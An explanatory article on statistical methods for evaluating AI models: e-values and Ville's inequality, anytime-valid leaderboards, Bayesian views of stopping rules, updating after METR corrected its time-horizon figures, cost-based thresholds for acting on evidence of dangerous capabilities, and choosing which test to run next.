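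If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. Quitting can't make the bets favourable, so the average final wealth is still at most $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than one time in twenty, the average would exceed $1. The limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the tester can check after every question and stop at $20 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

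At $16.40 the tester has to continue. An ordinary test planned in advance for exactly 40 disagreements would already be convincing, since equally good models would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one only 0.8% of the time. The e-value gives a limit of 1/16.4, or 6.1%, which is higher because the tester is allowed to look at the results at any time. If the new model wins the next two disagreements, the wealth rises to $25.60 and the tester can stop.

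A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) bet separately against every possible value of a model's accuracy and keep the values for which the winnings are still below $20. There is a 95% probability that all the resulting intervals contain the true value. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values in a similar way to evaluate a single model.

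For AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs on its simulated network, a simple bet against a success rate m spreads the dollar evenly over all the other possible rates. Its winnings are:

1 / (13 × m¹²)

This reaches 20 when m is 63%, so the interval runs from 63% to 100%. The ordinary Wilson interval was 76% to 100%, but it assumes that AISI planned exactly 12 runs. The wider interval is valid even if AISI stopped because the results looked good. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent.

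### When to multiply and when to average

Suppose three tests of one hypothesis give e-values of 8, 5 and 2. Two ways of merging them give very different answers:

Product: 8 × 5 × 2 = 80
Average: (8 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 5

With a threshold of 20, only the product is decisive. Vovk and Wang show that the average is valid under any dependence between the tests. The product is valid only if each e-value still has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. Independent tests meet this condition, and so do successive tests by laboratories that each design a fair bet on fresh data after reading what the others found.

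Multiplying results is misleading when they are repeats of one test. Suppose a bet pays $4 a quarter of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so its expected value is $1. Three articles report its result as if it came from three tests. Multiplying the three reported payoffs gives 64 a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 16. A reader who acts when the product reaches 20 will raise a false alarm 25% of the time instead of at most 5%. Averaging the three payoffs gives 4 when the bet wins, the same as counting the test once.

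Often a mixture of the two rules fits best. If the 8 and the 5 came from one harness and the 2 from a later test with new questions and separate software, the reader can average within the group and multiply across groups:

(8 + 5) / 2 × 2 = 13

Khosravi and Huo's method also uses both multiplication and averaging. For each pair of models, it multiplies the winnings from successive questions, which arrive in random order. It averages across pairs because all the models answer the same questions, which makes their scores dependent.

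Averaging is cautious. Ten e-values of 3 average to 3, whereas the earlier discount, with an error correlation of 0.3, turned ten likelihood ratios of 3 into about 19. The larger figure depends on knowing the correlation. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a rule that treats all the tests alike and works under every kind of dependence gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large. A reader who knows something about how the tests overlap should use that knowledge, and otherwise can use the average.

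Picking the largest of the three e-values is invalid because it can triple the expected value, just as publishing the best of several variants inflates a score. Replacing each gambler's current wealth with its highest past level also breaks the guarantee, even if the reader then averages these values.

The average of valid e-values is valid even when they are dependent, but averaging doesn't correct invalid ones. If a lenient grader favours the new model, the bets are no longer fair, so all three e-values and their average can be too large even when the models are equally good. The hypothesis has to allow for the shared bias. If a bias of up to 2 points is plausible, for example, the bets should be against "the new model scores at most 2 points higher".

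### Leaderboards that stay valid under repeated looks

Several 2026 papers apply these methods to AI evaluation. The table compares how often ordinary and anytime-valid methods produced false statements in simulations, when both were designed to do so at most 5% of the time.

| Simulation | Looks | Ordinary methods | Anytime-valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, no effect (Patra and Jha) | 100 | 37.6% | 2.2% |
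| Six equal models (Khosravi and Huo) | 200 | 30% to 51% | 1.6% |
| Six models, some of them tied (Khosravi and Huo) | 200 | 9.7% to 18% | 0.3% |
| Six models 0.4 points apart (Khosravi and Huo) | 200 | 4.6% to 11.7% | 0.2% |

The rates in the last column are well below 5%, which suggests that the methods use more data than they need. They can still save a lot of computing, because testing of a model can stop once there is enough data to answer the question about it. Khosravi and Huo replayed results from 395 older models on the MMLU test and asked which were in the top three. Most were clearly not, and settling the question for all 395 took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the twenty best models alone, it took 31%. The methods therefore save least when models are close rivals, as new frontier models usually are.

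The same data show that a ranking of strong models becomes certain slowly. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed half of the 190 true differences between the top twenty models, but on ARC-Challenge, a smaller science test, it had confirmed none.

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee has conditions that launch-week leaderboards rarely meet. The tester has to fix the list of models in advance, put the questions in random order, and score every model on each question until that model drops out. The guarantee doesn't cover a model released halfway through. A tester who plans only one early look can confirm more with ordinary methods.

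Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, address variation between repeated runs of a whole benchmark. They ran ten small open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs, always because of three closely matched models. Their method confirmed 41 of the 45 pairwise differences after two complete runs, while the fastest other method with the same guarantee needed six.

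That speed depends on the runs being independent, and on treating the questions within each run as independent. Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can check independence from the finished table of scores. New random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache, the state of the provider's servers or randomness in the grader. When the test design doesn't justify treating questions within a run as independent, they recommend using each complete run as one block, which is slower. On ACEBench, which tests how models use software tools, their faster method identified the top four models after 4 runs, while the whole-run version hadn't after 20. Either way, the conclusion applies only to these questions under this protocol.

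### Why Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the premise that the number of looks matters. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 12 runs. One tester had planned 12 runs, and another had planned to continue until the third failure. If p is the model's success rate, the probabilities of the result are:

Planned 12 runs: 220 × p⁹ × (1 − p)³
Planned three failures: 55 × p⁹ × (1 − p)³

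The constant in front differs, but it cancels when comparing two values of p, so both testers get the same likelihood ratio. A reader who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would update to Beta(10, 4) in either case. An ordinary significance test, however, depends on the plan. If the true rate were 50%, a result at least this good would occur 7.3% of the time under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. Bayesians consider it absurd for the tester's private intentions to change the interpretation of the same twelve runs.

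The argument is sound for someone who sees all the data and has a prior they believe. Early stopping then needs no separate correction, because the prior pulls a surprising early result back towards what was plausible beforehand. In the medical example, a reader who expected a benefit of 2 points, give or take 1.5, would estimate 3.5 after seeing a halfway result of 4.8.

Repeatedly checking results can mislead a reader who chose a prior for convenience. A flat prior treats enormous differences between models as no less plausible than tiny ones, so it doesn't pull estimates toward smaller differences. Using a flat prior and declaring a winner when the probability that either model is better passes 97.5% is equivalent to applying the ordinary 5% significance test. A reader who does this 100 times as results arrive for two equally good models will declare a false winner about 37% of the time.

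The argument also covers only the decision to stop, not the decision to publish. If a tester stops after a bad start and never publishes, the reader is missing data, and the chance of seeing a result depends on its value. The likelihood then has to include that selection.

The two approaches overlap, because a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio averaged over a prior, is itself an e-value (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*). The bet on AISI's 12 runs was an example. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate is exact when the hypothesis fixes a single value, such as a success rate of 63%. When the hypothesis covers a range and the Bayesian averages over it, the guarantee holds on average, and the false-alarm rate can be higher for some values in the range. A reader who trusts the prior can use the probability it gives. E-values are more useful when several readers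 with different priors have to accept one rule.

### When someone corrects a shared instrument

Updating sometimes means correcting earlier evidence. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake in its time horizon estimates, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Every conclusion based on those figures had to change at once, though by different amounts.

Suppose an older model had a horizon of 40 minutes and one released a year later had 320 minutes. If the correction lowers only the newer figure, by the full 20%, it becomes 256 minutes.

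| Conclusion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model's horizon | 320 minutes | 256 minutes |
| Ratio to the older model | 8 | 6.4 |
| Time for horizons to double | 4.0 months | 4.5 months |
| Time until the horizon reaches 2,560 minutes | 12 months | 15 months |
| Ratio to another recent model that also fell by 20% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The forecast moves by three months because the starting point is lower and the growth is slower. If three commentators then publish longer forecasts based on METR's figures, the reader still has only one piece of new evidence.

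The correct procedure is to replace the old figures with the new ones and redo the calculation. In the earlier example, five results showed an average gain of 8 points, which gave an estimate of 6.7 ± 2.1. Suppose a flaw in their common harness had inflated all five by a quarter, so the corrected average is 6.4. Redoing the calculation gives 5.5 ± 2.1, and the chance of a gain above 5 points falls from 79% to 59%. A reader who instead adds 6.4 to the old estimate as a new and independent result gets 6.6 ± 1.6, and the chance rises to 84% when it should have fallen.

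When scores are corrected, e-values have to be updated in the same way. The bets were settled using wrong scores, so the tester has to replay them with the corrected ones, even if the wealth had already passed 20. Khosravi and Huo note that their guarantee covers the benchmark as given, so a new answer key requires a new calculation.

The size of the correction also shows how large an unnoticed error in a careful organisation's figures can be. A reader who had allowed 5% for such errors in METR's figures should allow more next time. The table of what results share makes updating easier because it shows which rows to recalculate.

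### How much evidence is enough to act

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any threshold, but it doesn't say which threshold to use. As Polson and colleagues show, that depends on the prior odds and on the cost of each error. Take the decision whether to treat a model as having some capability. A false alarm means acting when the model lacks it, and a miss means failing to act when the model has it. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

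P(has it) × cost of a miss ≥ P(lacks it) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by P(lacks it) and by the cost of a miss gives:

Updated odds ≥ cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the evidence needed is:

Likelihood ratio ≥ (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / prior odds

The table applies this to a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

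| Decision | Cost of a false alarm against a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a company to the new model | 3 to 1 | 12 | 75% |
| Either error equally bad | 1 to 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Restrict access to a dangerous skill | 1 to 20 | 0.2 | 5% |

For the company in the first row, switching for too small a gain is three times as bad as missing a worthwhile one. The five early results gave a combined ratio of about 12, so the company would be almost indifferent between switching and staying, and a slightly higher guess at the error correlation would make staying the better choice. In the last row, the reader should act before seeing any evidence, and stopping would be justified only if evidence against the skill brought the ratio below 0.2.

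The same results can therefore justify restricting a model's cyber skills without justifying buying it for its coding. The harm from a wrong decision is often as uncertain as the evidence, but a reader can infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two possible mistakes. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 4 that a model is dangerous, and demands a likelihood ratio of 20 before restricting it, is treating a needless restriction as five times as bad as a missed danger.

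### "Cannot rule out" as a decision

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra illustrates two thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the top level for cyber risk in its safety framework. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical.

The August statement meant that the evidence against the capability was too weak to rule it out, not that the model had it. That is the right test when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, even a 6% chance of the capability is too high to dismiss. The statement wasn't proof, but readers who treated it as empty caution ignored real information, because a developer is more likely to say this about a dangerous model than a harmless one.

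Suppose a reader began at 20% and thought that OpenAI would make such a statement about 95% of models with the capability and 40% of models without it. The ratio is 2.4, and the probability rises to 37%. The reader then has to estimate how often the designation would follow, given that OpenAI had already made the August statement. If it would follow for 90% of models with the capability and 10% of those without, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 84%. These percentages are only illustrations, but the second ratio has to be conditional on the first statement because the two announcements came from one company and probably relied on many of the same tests.

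Two thresholds also make sense when some precautions are easier to reverse than others. A developer can tighten internal access while the probability is still low and loosen it within days. A formal designation is harder to undo, so it is reasonable to wait for stronger evidence before making one.

### Choose the next test

A further test is worth running if it could change the decision. In the five-result example, the 79% chance of a gain above 5 points is enough for a company that needs 50%, but not for one that needs 90%. The table shows how likely further evidence is to change each company's decision, calculated before anyone sees the result.

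| Next evidence | Brings confidence to 90% | Brings it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One more result of the same kind | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| Twenty more of the same kind | 22% | 3% |
| One result without the shared bias | 33% | 8% |

Another result from the same harness will almost certainly not change either decision, so it isn't worth running. The best next test is usually the one that has the least in common with the existing ones, even if it is less precise. In the example, each result has its own error of 3 points in addition to the shared bias. A test without that bias would be as useful as one more result from the same harness even if its error were about 10 points, and as useful as twenty more if its error were about 4 points. So a small trial on a company's own work, graded by its own staff, can be more useful than another public benchmark.

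The table of shared factors shows which one to change, such as an AI grader or an early checkpoint. The tasks should also match the intended use. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mix of tasks the reader cares about from the mix the tester samples. If only the overall comparison matters, the simplest design draws tasks in proportion to the reader's own use and pools them. Requiring a separate guarantee for each type of task as well makes the overall result much less precise. In Hait's simplest case, with J equally common types, the interval for the overall result becomes at least √J times as wide. With four types, the interval is at least twice as wide, so getting the same precision takes at least four times as many tasks.

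When tasks differ in price, the standard formula for a fixed budget sets the number of tasks of each type in proportion to:

share of use × spread of results / √cost

Suppose 80% of a company's use is short questions that cost $1 each to test and 20% is long projects that cost $100 each, with equally variable results. Dividing each share by the square root of the cost per test gives 0.8 and 0.02, so the company should test 40 short questions for every long project. It should still give long projects 20% of the weight when it averages the results.

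Hsu and Shekhar tested several rules that use earlier models' answers to pick the most informative question each time, and found that choosing questions at random sometimes did better. Poor predictions slow the method down, and so does giving some questions a very small chance of selection. Their paper is preliminary and the tests used synthetic data, but the result is a reason for caution in using such rules on a new frontier model, whose answers may not resemble those of earlier models.

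### What waiting costs

Waiting for a better test is itself a decision, and its cost depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model would leak customer data. Blocking a safe model for a year would cost $1 million in lost work, and using a leaky one for a year would cost $4 million. Without further evidence, the expected costs are:

Block the model: 0.7 × $1 million = $700,000
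Use the model: 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million

So the company should block it. A two-week test would flag 90% of leaky models and 10% of safe ones. If the company follows the test, its expected cost comes from the false alarms and the misses:

0.7 × 0.1 × $1 million + 0.3 × 0.1 × $4 million = $190,000

The test is therefore worth up to $510,000, far more than the cost of waiting two weeks for the result. Blocking the model during that time is cheaper, at about $27,000, than using it, which would cost about $46,000 if leaks occur evenly over the year.

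If leaks come early, the choice of whether to use the model while waiting matters much more. Suppose half of a year's damage occurs in the first two weeks, before the company learns how to configure the model. Using it while waiting would then cost $600,000, more than the test could save. Releasing a dangerous model without restrictions could also cause early harm, since a developer can't undo what attackers have already done with it.

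Waiting for more results is also worth less the sooner a model will be replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Even a good ten-week evaluation of the older model would have left a buyer only days to use the results before the successor arrived. After that, some of the findings would have served mainly as a prior for the new model.
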